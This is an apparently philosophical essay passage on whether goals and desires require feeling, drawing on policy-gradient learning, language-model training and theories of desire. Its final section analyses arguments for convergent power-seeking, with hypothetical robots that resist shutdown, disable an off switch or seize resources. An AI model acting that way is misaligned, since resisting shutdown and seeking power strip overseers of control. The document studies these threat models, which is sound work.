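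He can say this because he uses "affect" broadly, to include mild feelings, such as being moderately pleased with lunch, as well as neutral and momentary ones. A person can have several feelings at once. Every situation they can experience, remember or imagine comes with some feeling, which is stronger the more vivid or likely the situation seems.

On Shenhav's account, people do whatever leads towards better anticipated feelings and away from worse ones, and this is the "gradient" they follow. For example, a researcher writing a grant application the day before it is due might have in mind the relief of submitting it, the dread of missing the deadline, an unread email and her growing hunger. Each thing she could do makes some of these outcomes more likely and others less so. The deadline keeps her writing at noon, but by half past one she is hungry enough to go and eat. Shenhav thinks "goal"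 is just our name for the direction in which these feelings happen to be pulling her, so when an observer says she has switched goals, that direction has changed.

The paper allows for everything to be scored on one scale of pleasantness but doesn't require it, since different feelings could influence behaviour in parallel without being converted into a common measure. Shenhav seems to have gone further in a talk in March 2026. According to the organiser's report, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)* (Hadi, 2026), he said that people value many kinds of things but that a single value code is common to them all.

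Shenhav limits the hypothesis by setting aside habits and other behaviour that may run without value. He also leaves open how much motivated behaviour could continue without affect.

### The problem of choosing goals

Shenhav's main argument is that other theories don't explain where goals come from. In a laboratory, the experimenter supplies the goal, such as naming the colour of a word or scoring points in a video game. Psychologists can then explain how people pay attention, notice errors and correct them. Outside the laboratory, people have to choose their own goals. A researcher with a grant application to finish, for example, must decide whether to write, answer the phone or go to the gym. Shenhav calls this the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little man in the head who does what a theory was supposed to explain.

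Shenhav finds the usual answers unconvincing. A fixed ranking of goals fails because people put up with hunger and pain for the sake of their friends. Adding up the expected reward from each goal is circular, because how rewarding something is depends on which goals a person has. If a "cold" system calculates value while a "hot" one feels it, something else has to decide between them when they disagree. Hadi asked whether a brain circuit could simply have learned which goal to pursue in each situation. Shenhav replied that this might work for a video game, but that in real life the circuit would need an answer ready for every combination of goals and interruptions. He doubts that even brushing one's teeth is routine enough for this to work.

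This is a fair complaint about models that begin with an instructed goal, but Shenhav's account has a similar gap. It doesn't yet explain why some outcomes come to mind and others don't, or how outcomes become associated with feelings, and he lists both as open questions. He also allows that some people seek excitement and others calm, and something has to set these preferences, which he calls "affective goals", too.

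If the argument works, it shows that a person needs some way of evaluating outcomes that applies across all her activities. A score with no feeling attached could do that. Shenhav means felt valence, since he describes affect as a basic property of conscious experience, but solving the goal-selection problem requires only evaluative valence.

### Predictions, and the charge of relabelling

If Shenhav's hypothesis is right, measures of how people expect to feel should predict their choices better than the objective size of the rewards does. Anticipated feelings should also explain whether people engage with a task at all. In the talk, Shenhav described a study by one of his students in which people listed their goals for the coming day and rated how good it would be to complete each one and how bad it would be not to. The ratings of how bad it would be were the better predictor of which goals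 people pursued.

If the brain calculated value first and feelings merely reflected the result, the calculation would affect both the ratings and the choices, so these results would not be surprising. A more distinctive prediction is that the same representation of an outcome drives both reflexive and deliberate behaviour. Evidence from rats fits this prediction poorly, because blocking dopamine weakens the pull of cues but leaves incentive learning intact. Shenhav could answer that one representation feeds two pathways and the drugs block only one of them.

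The vmPFC patients who failed the devaluation test despite normal pleasure ratings are also awkward for his view. He could say that their anticipated pleasure had not changed to match their actual pleasure, but testing this would require measuring anticipated pleasure.

At the talk, Rosa Cao asked whether a researcher in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards, couldn't just say that the goal is to maximise affect. Shenhav partly agreed. He thought the real difference was that standard reinforcement learning assumes fixed goals and stores a value for every action in advance, whereas people look a short way ahead, adjust and look again. He compared the human approach to model predictive control, a technique used in self-driving cars.

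The comparison with a car's controller helps his critics. The controller predicts where the car could be over the next few seconds, scores the possibilities, acts on the best one and repeats the process. Short-range planning is therefore a real alternative to stored action values, but engineers already build systems that do it without feelings. The hypothesis's remaining distinctive claim is that in people the scores are feelings, and neither the planning argument nor the goal-selection argument establishes that.

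### Adjusting a policy directly

An opposite proposal is that choosing does not involve value at all. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule or network that maps situations to actions, and a value function estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action. Many methods learn a value function and then pick the action with the highest value. In *Value-free reinforcement learning*, Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021) favour policy-gradient methods, a simpler family that adjusts the policy directly. They think these models explain several behavioural and neural findings more simply. Hayden and Niv, who reject a default common currency, make the same suggestion.

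The mathematical basis is the policy-gradient theorem, which Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved in a general form. For a task that ends after some number of steps, with later rewards counting as much as earlier ones, it is:

∇J(θ) = E[ Σₜ Q(sₜ, aₜ) ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

The symbols mean the following:

- θ is the list of adjustable numbers in the policy, such as the weights of a neural network.
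- J(θ) is the total reward the policy earns on average.
- ∇ is the gradient, a list of how steeply a quantity rises as each number in θ increases.
- sₜ is the situation, or state, at step t, and aₜ is the action the agent takes there.
- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to that action in that state.
- Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the total reward to expect, from that step onwards, after taking the action and then following the policy.
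- Σₜ adds up the steps of one attempt at the task, and E averages over many attempts.

To earn more reward, the agent should make each action more likely in proportion to how much reward it leads to. Sutton and colleagues showed that the formula for the policy gradient has no term for how changing the policy changes which situations the agent gets into. The agent can therefore estimate the gradient from its own experience without knowing how its world works.

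It usually doesn't know Q either. REINFORCE, an earlier algorithm by Ronald Williams, replaces Q with the reward the agent actually went on to receive:

change in θ = α Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here α is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of each adjustment, and Rₜ is the sum of the rewards from step t to the end of the attempt.

### One update by hand

Suppose a program chooses between a left button, which pays 2 points, and a right button, which pays 1. It has two adjustable numbers, x for left and y for right, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities:

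π(left) = eˣ / (eˣ + eʸ)

The program presses right with the remaining probability. Both numbers start at 0, so each button has a probability of 0.5. The program happens to press left and gets 2 points.

To apply REINFORCE, we need the slope of log π(left) with respect to each number. For x it is 1 − π(left), or 0.5, and for y it is −π(right), or −0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the update is:

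change in x = 0.2 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.2

change in y = 0.2 × 2 × (−0.5) = −0.2

The new probability of pressing left is e^0.2 / (e^0.2 + e^−0.2), which is about 0.60.

If the program now presses right and gets 1 point, the same calculation makes right more likely, and the probability of left drops back to 0.54. That seems perverse, since right is the worse button, but any positive reward strengthens the action that preceded it. The program still learns, because left earns bigger adjustments. When it presses left 60% of the time, the average change in x is

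0.6 × (0.2 × 2 × 0.4) − 0.4 × (0.2 × 1 × 0.6) = 0.048

which is positive, so x drifts upwards.

Programmers usually reduce this back-and-forth by subtracting a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward so far. After the first press the average is 2, so the 1 point from the right button counts as −1, and the probability of left rises to about 0.65 instead of falling. Sutton and colleagues note that such a baseline doesn't change the average direction of learning but can greatly affect how noisy the learning is.

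The numbers x and y aren't estimates of reward, although they may look like values. Adding 1,000 to both would not change what the program does. The gap between them also tends to keep widening during training, even though the reward for left never exceeds 2. By contrast, the running estimates in the model of the gambling task track what each deck pays.

### Do animals learn this way?

There is some evidence that animals learn a policy directly rather than deriving it from learned values. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* fitted two models to the behaviour of nine mice as they learned to collect a reward that followed a cue. A REINFORCE-type model, which learns a policy directly, fitted the data better than a value-learning model with the same number of free parameters.

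People don't always behave like pure policy learners. In *Learning relative values in the striatum induces violations of normative decision making*, participants learned to choose between options and then faced new comparisons. They did no better than chance on one kind, which policy learning could explain, since they had no policy for it yet. But on another kind they preferred the option that had been relatively better before, which suggests that they had stored something about the options themselves.

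Neural recordings don't easily show whether a neuron encodes an action's value or the probability of choosing it. An action that has been well rewarded usually has both a high value and a high probability of being chosen, so a neuron that tracks one will seem to track the other. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) shows that researchers can mistake neurons that encode a policy for neurons that encode values, even when the policy was learned without any values.

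### The value that learning still needs

Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, object to calling policy-gradient agents "value-free". Such an agent keeps no values to consult when it acts, but it needs them to learn, because Q appears in the policy-gradient theorem. This also applies to REINFORCE, where the reward total Rₜ is an estimate of Q from a single attempt. The agent uses the estimate once to adjust the policy and then discards it, so Fox and Loewenstein call such values "volatile". They point out that value-based methods do the reverse, keeping the values and deriving a policy from them when needed.

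This is easy to miss because so many experiments involve one-step choices. If each choice is rewarded immediately and has no effect on what comes later, the immediate reward equals Rₜ. The two buttons work like this, and so, more or less, does the Iowa gambling task. An agent in such a task seems to need only reward, not value, to learn.

Now suppose that the left button gives 1 point and ends the game, while the right button gives nothing but opens a door to a room with 5 points. An agent that learned only from immediate reward would strengthen left by 1 with each left press and never strengthen right, so it would end up pressing left nearly always. If it learned instead from the total reward that follows each press, left would count for 1 and right for 5, so it would learn to press right.

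*Reinforcement Learning and its Connections with Neuroscience and Psychology* (Subramanian, Chitlangia and Baths, 2020) gives the example of cooking, where nobody knows whether a dish is good until the recipe is finished. Chopping the onions brings no reward by itself, so the learning process has to connect the taste at the end with the steps that led to it. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. The REINFORCE algorithm handles it crudely, by crediting each step with all the reward that came after it, and has to store the whole attempt until the end. Sutton and colleagues add that it learns much more slowly than methods that learn a value function.

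The psychiatrist and philosopher Chandra Sripada goes further than Fox and Loewenstein in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making and intersystem competition* (2026), arguing that every reinforcement learning algorithm uses a common currency either during decisions or during learning. In policy-gradient learning, the total reward puts food and safety on a single scale, even if the agent never uses that scale when it acts.

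Sripada also argues that a finished policy conveys information about value because it recommends the actions that maximise value. This argument is less persuasive. In his own example, an agent that has mastered rock, paper, scissors plays each a third of the time, and we can't infer from those proportions what winning is worth. Similarly, someone has to compare distances to write directions for the shortest route, but the directions needn't list any distances, and a driver can follow them without making the comparison.

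The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bennett and colleagues are right that an agent can act well without consulting stored values, and Fox and Loewenstein are right that it needed an evaluative signal to learn to act well. None of their arguments requires that signal to be a feeling. Sripada explicitly defines value by its effect on decisions and sets aside its links to pleasure and pain.

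### How language models are trained

A language model is a policy in this sense. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of a word), and the network gives a probability to every possible token.

Developers first pretrain the network on an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. At each point the network predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. The adjustment follows the gradient of log π, as in REINFORCE, but the token comes from the text rather than from the network. Every token also counts equally, as if each had a reward of 1, whether or not the sentence did its writer any good.

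The people who wrote the training text, however, usually wanted something. A customer who writes to an airline wants her money back, so she describes the delay, cites the rules and threatens to go to the regulator. A network that has learned to predict such letters can write an equally forceful one. It has learned a pattern of behaviour that customers' motives produced, but learning it did not require the network to feel their annoyance.

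Developers then usually train the network to give better answers. They may first have it imitate good answers, which is more of the same kind of learning. In reinforcement learning, the network instead writes its own answers and something scores them. The score may come from a second network that has learned which answers people prefer, or from a program that checks a mathematical result or runs code. The training program then makes the tokens in high-scoring answers more likely and those in low-scoring answers less likely.

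In a task with many steps, such as writing a 2,000-token solution, the only score may come at the end. The immediate reward for each of the first 1,999 tokens is then zero, so training has to use the total reward. In the simplest version, every token gets the same credit, including those in a mistake that the model later corrected. Developers also need a baseline to compare each score with. Some sample several answers to the same question and use the group's average. Others train a critic, a network that predicts the score from the text so far.

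People who use the finished model normally get only the policy. Its weights stay fixed during a conversation, and it receives no reward. If a user types "Well done!", the model processes those words as more text, and they don't strengthen what it just did. A developer might later train the model on the conversation, which would be further learning. Some systems do evaluate answers during use, by generating several and using a scoring network to pick one. The value signal is then outside the language model but inside the larger system.

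Fox and Loewenstein argue that a policy-gradient agent is the entire algorithm, including the part that estimates value and updates the policy. That makes sense for a rat, which carries its learning machinery with it. But a language model's developer runs that machinery separately, then releases the policy without it. Someone who thinks choice requires valence could reply that the model got its direction from the people who wrote its training text and judged its answers. That may be true, but this direction still guides what the model does once those people are no longer involved.

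### What a finished policy may still compute

A deployed model may still contain evaluations. The training method doesn't require the network to represent how good an outcome is, but it doesn't prevent this either. The program with two buttons can't contain such a representation, because it consists of only two numbers. A large network, however, has to respond well to situations that didn't occur in training, and it can't store a separate response for each. Working out which plan would go better may be one of the most efficient ways to produce the right tokens. If so, training could create an internal evaluation without anyone designing one.

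As an example of outcome devaluation, suppose a language model is about to book the cheapest flight to Oslo when the user mentions that the meeting has moved to the morning, so that flight would arrive too late. The program with two buttons would need many more presses to learn that a button had lost its value, but the language model can change its choice at once, without any reward or change to its weights, because the news is part of its input. If it does this reliably, in cases unlike those in its training, then something in it probably registers that the cheap flight has become worse, which would be evaluative valence at the moment of acting.

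A shallower explanation is that people who write about missing a meeting tend to write about changing flights, and the model follows that pattern. Some evaluations inside the network also wouldn't be the model's own. A model can continue a story about a boy who is afraid of dogs more easily if it represents that a dog coming through the gate is bad for him, but this needn't affect which flight the model books. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to find the internal signal and check whether changing it changes what the model chooses.

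## Whether a desire must involve feeling

Suppose researchers do find such a signal. It marks the cheap flight to Oslo as worse once the meeting has moved, and when they alter it, the model books a different flight. A critic could still say that the model doesn't want its user to arrive on time, because it feels nothing. More measurements wouldn't settle this, since her claim is about what a desire is. In *Desire*, Schroeder (2006) sorts theories by what they treat as essential to wanting something: a tendency to act, pleasure, or a role in learning from reward.

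### Desire as a disposition to act

David Hume called reason the "slave of the passions". According to the Humean theory of motivation, a belief can't move someone to act without a desire. Someone who knows that the milk has run out won't go to the shop for more unless she also wants milk. Neil Sinhababu, who defends the theory, holds that action requires only a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He also holds that reasoning can't change what people desire unless it starts from something they already desire.

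Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defended the Humean theory without treating desires as feelings, so his version does not imply that choice needs felt valence. He relied on the idea of "direction of fit", which philosophers trace to Elizabeth Anscombe. In her example, a man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the detective's notes don't match the basket, the notes are wrong, but if the shopping list doesn't match, the man has to change what is in the basket. Beliefs are like the notes and desires are like the list. On Smith's account, your belief that there is milk in the fridge tends to disappear when you see an empty shelf, while your desire for milk in the fridge persists and disposes you to buy some.

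He then argued, without mentioning pleasure, that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, that having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and that any such state is a desire.

The argument works partly because "desire" covers so much. *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), a reply to Smith, objects that he had not settled the dispute in the Humeans' favour. Some anti-Humeans think that judging something good can move a person by itself. Suppose a mother dreads a school meeting but goes because she thinks she should. These anti-Humeans would say that her judgement moved her. Smith could say that if it disposed her to go, she had a desire to go. She did not have to look forward to the meeting on either description.

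The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a problem for theories that define desire as a disposition to act. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make her double-fault, and the thought itself makes her serve that way. She is disposed to do what she believes will lead to a double fault, but she doesn't want one. Some philosophers therefore define a desire as a state whose function is to produce action, which excludes her belief about the serve. People also seem to want things they can't act to bring about, such as never having been born. Defenders of the theory can call these wishes rather than desires.

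Suppose that engineers trained a warehouse robot by giving it points for delivering parcels, and that the robot feels nothing. It tracks which doors are open, and when one is shut, it takes whatever other route its map shows will get the parcel to its destination. If the map counts as a set of beliefs, the robot meets Smith's conditions for wanting the parcel delivered. It would still meet them after the engineers stopped giving it points.

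### Desire as pleasure

Carolyn Morillo argued that desires are episodes of pleasure. Her reasoning was that episodes of pleasure are releases of dopamine, and that these releases, together with belief, cause action. The evidence is against identifying pleasure with dopamine release. Rats without dopamine still show pleasure reactions to sugar, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the dopamine system.

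Other pleasure-based theories don't depend on dopamine. Galen Strawson holds in *Mental Reality* (1994) that wanting something is mainly a matter of being pleased if it happens and unhappy if it doesn't. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, thinks this is nearly right but fails for people like Charlotte, who wants to watch a sport called bossaball again, but only while she is unsure whether she will get the chance. She loses interest as soon as she believes she will, so she has a desire but no tendency to be pleased when it comes true. Smithies therefore proposes that to desire something is to feel, or be disposed to feel, pleasure in it when you imagine it or displeasure when you imagine its absence.

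An objection in Roughley's *Wanting and Affect* also applies to this version. You may be disposed to enjoy a food you have never heard of, but you would look for it only once you came to believe that you would enjoy it. If desires were dispositions to feel pleasure, people would therefore act on their beliefs about their desires rather than on the desires themselves.

Smithies accepts that moving people to act is not part of what a desire is. One of his main arguments uses a character invented by Warren Quinn, "radioman", who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, but not because he wants to hear music or the news. Smithies says that this disposition gives radioman no reason to turn on a radio, whereas wanting something for its own sake always gives a person some reason to pursue it. Smithies concludes that radioman has no desire to turn on radios, and that the missing element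 is pleasure in the thought of doing so. Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, is inclined to say that radioman does want to turn them on and has at least some reason to, if not a very good one.

We can predict that radioman will turn on a silent radio when he sees one without settling this disagreement. Whether he has a good reason matters for judging whether his behaviour makes sense, but lacking one doesn't make him less likely to do it.

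Smithies does not claim that people need feelings to act. He discusses a man who does his duty because he believes it is right and takes no pleasure even in the thought of doing it. Smithies accepts that this man has no desire to do his duty, so he rejects the Humean theory. Some of Kent Berridge's rats, when given extra dopamine, can be eager to eat food that they appear to find disgusting. Smithies classes them, like radioman, as motivated without desire.

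This is a problem for anyone who argues that a machine without feelings cannot pursue anything, because the argument requires both that desires involve feeling and that actions involve desires. In 1987 Smith argued that actions involve desires, but his account of desire leaves feeling out. Smithies holds that desires involve feeling, but gives up the claim that actions must involve desires. One could hold both claims, and according to Smithies, Smith's later work does give pleasure a more prominent role. But someone who holds both has to say that the dutiful man secretly enjoys the thought of his duty, or that he isn't really acting.

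### Desire as what drives learning

Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) starts from the brain's dopamine system, as Morillo's theory does. He agrees with her that this system is the common cause of much that we associate with desire, including action and pleasure. But he thinks its output is a learning signal and pleasure is one of that signal's effects. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. If a boy wants his father's approval, seeing his father nod sets off the signal and strengthens his tendency to do whatever he was just doing. He will probably also feel pleased and try to earn another nod, but these are normal results of the desire, not the desire itself.

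The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on this theory, a creature that by its nature can neither move nor feel could still have desires, so long as it can represent things and learn in the right way. It could desire sunny days without enjoying them or being moved to do anything about them. Many people find this hard to accept. Schroeder replies that science can discover what desires are, and that the discovery may not match the features we usually use to recognize them.

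On this theory, a being that learns from reward but feels nothing can have desires, but only if its own representation of the outcome drives the learning. The program with two buttons gets its points from outside and represents nothing, so it has no desires. The warehouse robot more plausibly has desires if its recognition that a parcel has arrived produces the reward signal. The case is less clear if a separate program counts the parcels and sends the robot a number.

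Suppose the engineers then remove the robot's learning machinery. It still drives the same routes and goes round locked doors, but its representations no longer produce any learning. On Schroeder's theory, it seems to have lost its desires, although its behaviour is unchanged. The theory is therefore a poor guide to what a trained machine will do, even if it explains human desire well.

### Creatures that feel but cannot act

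Strawson argued against theories like Smith's with a story about the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who are rooted to the ground and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, emotions and desires, but their bodies can't produce behaviour and they have no disposition to behave. If they can long for sunshine, a desire need not involve any disposition to act.

Strawson argues that the Weather Watchers have no disposition to act, even if they would act given suitable bodies, because the conditions that trigger a disposition can't include turning the thing into an agent. Milligan (2007) defends this rule in *Whimsical Desires*. He is disposed to applaud at the end of a Wagner opera, but a heap of the same chemicals as his body is not, even if it would applaud once someone arranged it into a person. A paralysed person is different because she is already an agent and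 may be trying to move.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Weather Watchers have desires. According to Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), they think a person desires something only if she could do at least one thing that she hasn't ruled out as a way to help bring it about. Milligan challenges this view with a more ordinary example. You can want a friend's theory about a distant planet to be correct, purely for the friend's sake, even though nothing you do will affect the planet. It seems odd to call this only a pretend desire, though Döring and Eker could call it a hope.

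Even if Strawson is right, the Weather Watchers don't help show that action needs feeling, because they feel without acting, and the question is whether anything can act without feeling. Roughley also asks why Strawson lets his creatures lose their dispositions to act but not their capacity for pleasure. He imagines "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who have lost both but still set standards for the weather and notice whether it meets them. For Roughley, that is the core of wanting, an attitude one could express by saying "Let it be sunny". He admits we might not call it wanting in everyday speech. This attitude is close to evaluative valence alone, without felt valence or motivational force.

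### Creatures that act but do not feel good or bad

In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers describes beings who fit the question better. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*, though his are more extreme. They are conscious, and may have rich perceptions and thoughts, but they never feel pleasure, pain or anything else positive or negative. They wouldn't go to a good restaurant to enjoy the food, but they might want to advance science, help the people around them or have a family. They pursue these goals without enjoying either the prospect or the success.

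Chalmers invented the Vulcans to argue that a being can matter morally without being able to suffer. If they are possible, felt valence isn't necessary for choosing and pursuing goals. They have experiences, though, so they differ from a machine that feels nothing. In his later paper, Chalmers grants for the sake of argument that even "zombies", beings that resemble people but have no consciousness, have such affectless desires.

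Strawson had already imagined similar beings, the Aldebaranians, who have beliefs, sensations and thoughts but no affect. He thought a creature incapable of affect could have no genuine conscious desires. Chalmers quotes a related suggestion from Kant, that rational beings without pleasure or displeasure would understand everything "without being moved". Chalmers replies that we do many mundane things that bring us no pleasure, and that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking. He thinks a Vulcan can be moved by judging that a goal is important.

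The everyday cases are weak evidence, because a person who takes out the rubbish without enjoying it may still be avoiding a slightly unpleasant feeling. The research on wanting and liking is stronger evidence, although the animals in it may have had feelings that nobody measured.

Chalmers's story of the Vulcans cannot fill this gap, because he stipulates that they pursue science and doesn't describe the mechanism that turns their judgements into action. If the story is coherent, it refutes the claim that action involves feeling by definition. But it doesn't show that such a creature could evolve or that a human brain could work this way. We can also imagine a bee the size of a horse flying, though its wings could never lift it. Kant's and Strawson's inability to imagine affectless beings with desires doesn't settle the question either, because their own desires probably came with feelings,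 which may have limited what they could imagine.

No known human is a Vulcan. Chalmers mentions Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who can't feel pain and has little or no experience of fear, anxiety or sadness. But she has plenty of positive experiences, so we can't tell from her case what would happen if those disappeared too. In anhedonia, which often accompanies depression, people lose much or all of their ability to feel pleasure, but some researchers think they mainly lose motivation.

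### Pain that people do not mind

Pain asymbolia is a rare condition in which people report pain but don't mind it. They can say that a pinprick hurts and can distinguish a sharp pain from a dull one. In 1988 the neurologist Marcelo Berthier and his colleagues described six such patients, all with brain damage that included the insula. They didn't pull away from painful stimuli as other people do, and some of them smiled during the tests. They also didn't react to threatening gestures.

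Many philosophers conclude that the sensation of pain is separate from its unpleasantness, because a patient can have the sensation and be indifferent to it. Such cases count against the view that the sensation alone motivates us, but they don't settle whether desire must involve feeling. A pleasure-based theorist can say that the patients have no desire for the pain to stop because it no longer feels bad. Smith could say that they have no such desire because they are no longer disposed to stop it. The patients lost both the unpleasantness and the disposition to avoid the pain, so the cases don't show whether one depends on the other.

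The philosopher Colin Klein thinks the patients have lost something more general, their concern for their own bodies. This would explain why a raised fist doesn't bother them either. We would learn more from a patient who didn't mind the heat of a stove but reliably took his hand away because burns heal slowly. He would act as a Vulcan would, at least where pain is concerned.

Smithies discusses David Lewis's imaginary "madman", a case that separates unpleasantness from avoidance in a different way. The madman's pain feels as awful as ours, but his brain is wired so that pain moves him to prolong it, and he keeps his hand over the flame. Smithies says the madman wants the pain to stop but isn't motivated to stop it, whereas on Smith's account he wants it to continue. We would care about how he feels if we had to decide whether to pull his hand away, but to predict whether he will keep it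 there, we need to know how his brain is wired.

### Motives that a system simply generates

These accounts mostly assume that an agent has aims and try to explain what having them consists in. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, asks where aims come from. On a common view, an individual adopts a goal because achieving it has brought a reward before or is expected to bring one. Sloman calls this reward-based motivation. He contrasts it with architecture-based motivation, in which a mechanism in the system creates a goal whenever certain conditions hold. The mechanism is like a reflex, but it produces a motive instead of a movement.

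A hypothetical young crow has a mechanism that gives it the goal of removing any lid it sees, though it doesn't expect food or fun. It has to work out how to get each lid off, and it may give up if a cat appears. Crows with this mechanism might leave more offspring because they learn how objects come apart, but no crow needs to know this or receive any reward. A real crow may well enjoy removing lids, but Sloman argues that the goal doesn't depend on the enjoyment.

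Natural selection explains why the crow has the mechanism, much as past training explains a finished policy. Even if selection counts as a kind of reward, since it favoured crows with useful goals, it acted on the crow's ancestors and doesn't put a reward signal inside the crow.

Architecture-based motives suggest an answer to Shenhav's question about where goals come from, but they help less to explain how an agent chooses between goals. If the crow is hungry when it sees a lid, something has to determine whether it looks for food first. A fixed order of priority might be enough for a crow, but if Shenhav is right, it would not be enough for people.

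With such a motive, the crow might also pass only part of the standard test for goal-directed action. It would stop pulling a string if pulling no longer removed the lid. But it might go on removing lids even if the open jars began to smell disgusting, because the mechanism responds to lids and not to how the result turned out last time.

### What counts as valenced motivation

The table applies each account to a being that learns from reward but has no feelings.

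| Account | What the being needs in order to want something | Sense of valence | Can the being want things? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith (1987) | A disposition to do what it believes will bring the thing about | Motivational force | Yes, if it has states that work as beliefs |
| Strawson and Smithies | Pleasure in the thing, or a disposition to feel it | Felt valence | No, though on Smithies's view it might still act |
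| Schroeder | A representation of the thing that drives reward learning | Evaluative valence, during learning | Yes, while its own representations drive the learning |
| Roughley | A standard for how things should be | Evaluative valence | Yes, if it also has beliefs |
| Chalmers on Vulcans | A judgement that the goal matters, which moves it to act | Evaluative valence and motivational force | Probably, though Vulcans themselves are conscious |

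Sloman's distinction doesn't fit in the table because it concerns the source of a motive. An architecture-based motive has motivational force because it makes the crow work on the lid. It has evaluative valence only in the thin sense that a removed lid meets the goal and a stuck one doesn't. The crow need not have learned that removing lids is worth anything.

The critic of the flight-booking model could adopt Smithies's theory and say truthfully that, if the model feels nothing, it doesn't want its user to reach Oslo on time. But that theory also allows action without desire, so it gives her no reason to expect the model to book the wrong flight, or to give up when the airline's website rejects its first attempt.

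## What the arguments for convergent power-seeking assume

If the airline's website rejected the flight-booking model and the model tried another route, it would be pursuing its goal by a means its user had never mentioned. The arguments for convergent power-seeking concern more worrying means of this kind, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources. The people who developed these arguments wrote a lot about what an agent with goals would do, and much less about how a goal produces action.

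### Drives that are not urges

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave an early and influential version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He predicts that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he means "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Something can have a drive in this sense without having an urge. A river, for example, tends to flood low fields unless someone builds a bank.

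His best-known example is a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. If it reasons well about how to win, it will work out that it can't win games while switched off and that more computing power would improve its play. Unless its designers take precautions, he expects it to resist being switched off and to gather resources at other people's expense.

Omohundro's argument starts from a system that already seeks goals. He reasons that such a system will improve itself to reach them, and will come to behave like the rational agent of economics, whose utility function gives every outcome a number. He therefore assumes that the system acts on its goals and treats its own design as something it can change to achieve them.

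Inconsistent preferences are supposed to push an agent towards economic rationality because they lead to losses, as with the customer who keeps paying to swap one concert ticket for another. But AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that coherence arguments can't reshape an irrational creature by themselves. The losses could give the agent an incentive to reform its own preferences, but it would have to notice them and start changing itself without being told to. Developers might instead discard systems that waste money, but Tarsney is sceptical that this sort of selection would leave only agents that maximise expected utility.

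In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) likes the brevity of the word "drive" but warns that it suggests a human urge, a pull that a person's willpower may or may not resist. He notes that most people fill in their tax returns without feeling driven to.

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in *Scientific American* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They argued, as the Human Progress newsletter also does, that machines never went through the natural selection that gave animals a survival instinct.

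Stuart Russell, another computer scientist, replied with the example of a robot that gets a reward only for fetching coffee. His slogan, which Tarsney repeats, is "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose there is a 5% chance that someone will switch the robot off on the way, and that it can disable the switch. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 95% to 100%, so a robot that ranks plans only by that chance will do it, even if it has no fear of death or desire for power.

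LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to stay on once it had delivered the coffee, and that a sensible designer would put safeguards into its objective. Both points are fair, but they concern how long the robot's goal lasts and what else its objective includes. Neither shows that a machine without a survival instinct has no reason to protect itself.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who wrote one of the leading statements of the case for catastrophe, doesn't base his argument on human-like drives either. In a passage Tarsney quotes, he says that power helps with accomplishing objectives "almost by definition". An agent with harmful objectives therefore has an incentive to gain power even if it gets nothing else from having it.

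Zador and LeCun's observation still weakens a common piece of evidence for convergence, which is that people save money, seek promotion and sometimes conquer their neighbours. If evolution gave people a direct liking for status and influence, this behaviour is weaker evidence that reasoning about means would lead any intelligent agent to do the same. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who takes the danger seriously, makes the same point, noting that humans took over the planet without anybody planning it over centuries, as many individuals each extended their own influence a little.

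### Bostrom and the theory of desire

Bostrom defends two theses, orthogonality and instrumental convergence. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and reasoning about means and ends.

The Humean theory of motivation would protect the orthogonality thesis from the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover what is morally good and that this knowledge would move it to act well. On the Humean theory, knowledge alone couldn't move the machine. But Bostrom doesn't want his thesis to depend on Hume, and he describes other ways it could be true. Beliefs might be able to motivate, but a strong enough standing desire would override them. A machine might become very intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that motivate. Or it might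 be so unlike us that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire, although it still steers the world effectively towards some result.

On the last possibility, the thesis doesn't depend on any theory of desire. A critic who says that machines can't have desires because they can't feel pleasure has not shown that they can't steer. But "goal" then means little more than the result that the machine tends to bring about, and we have to find out separately whether a given program steers towards anything.

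These remarks are about which goals a machine could have. Convergence also requires the machine to take the means to its goals. Defining intelligence as skill doesn't guarantee that, since a person can be very good at planning and never act on her plans.

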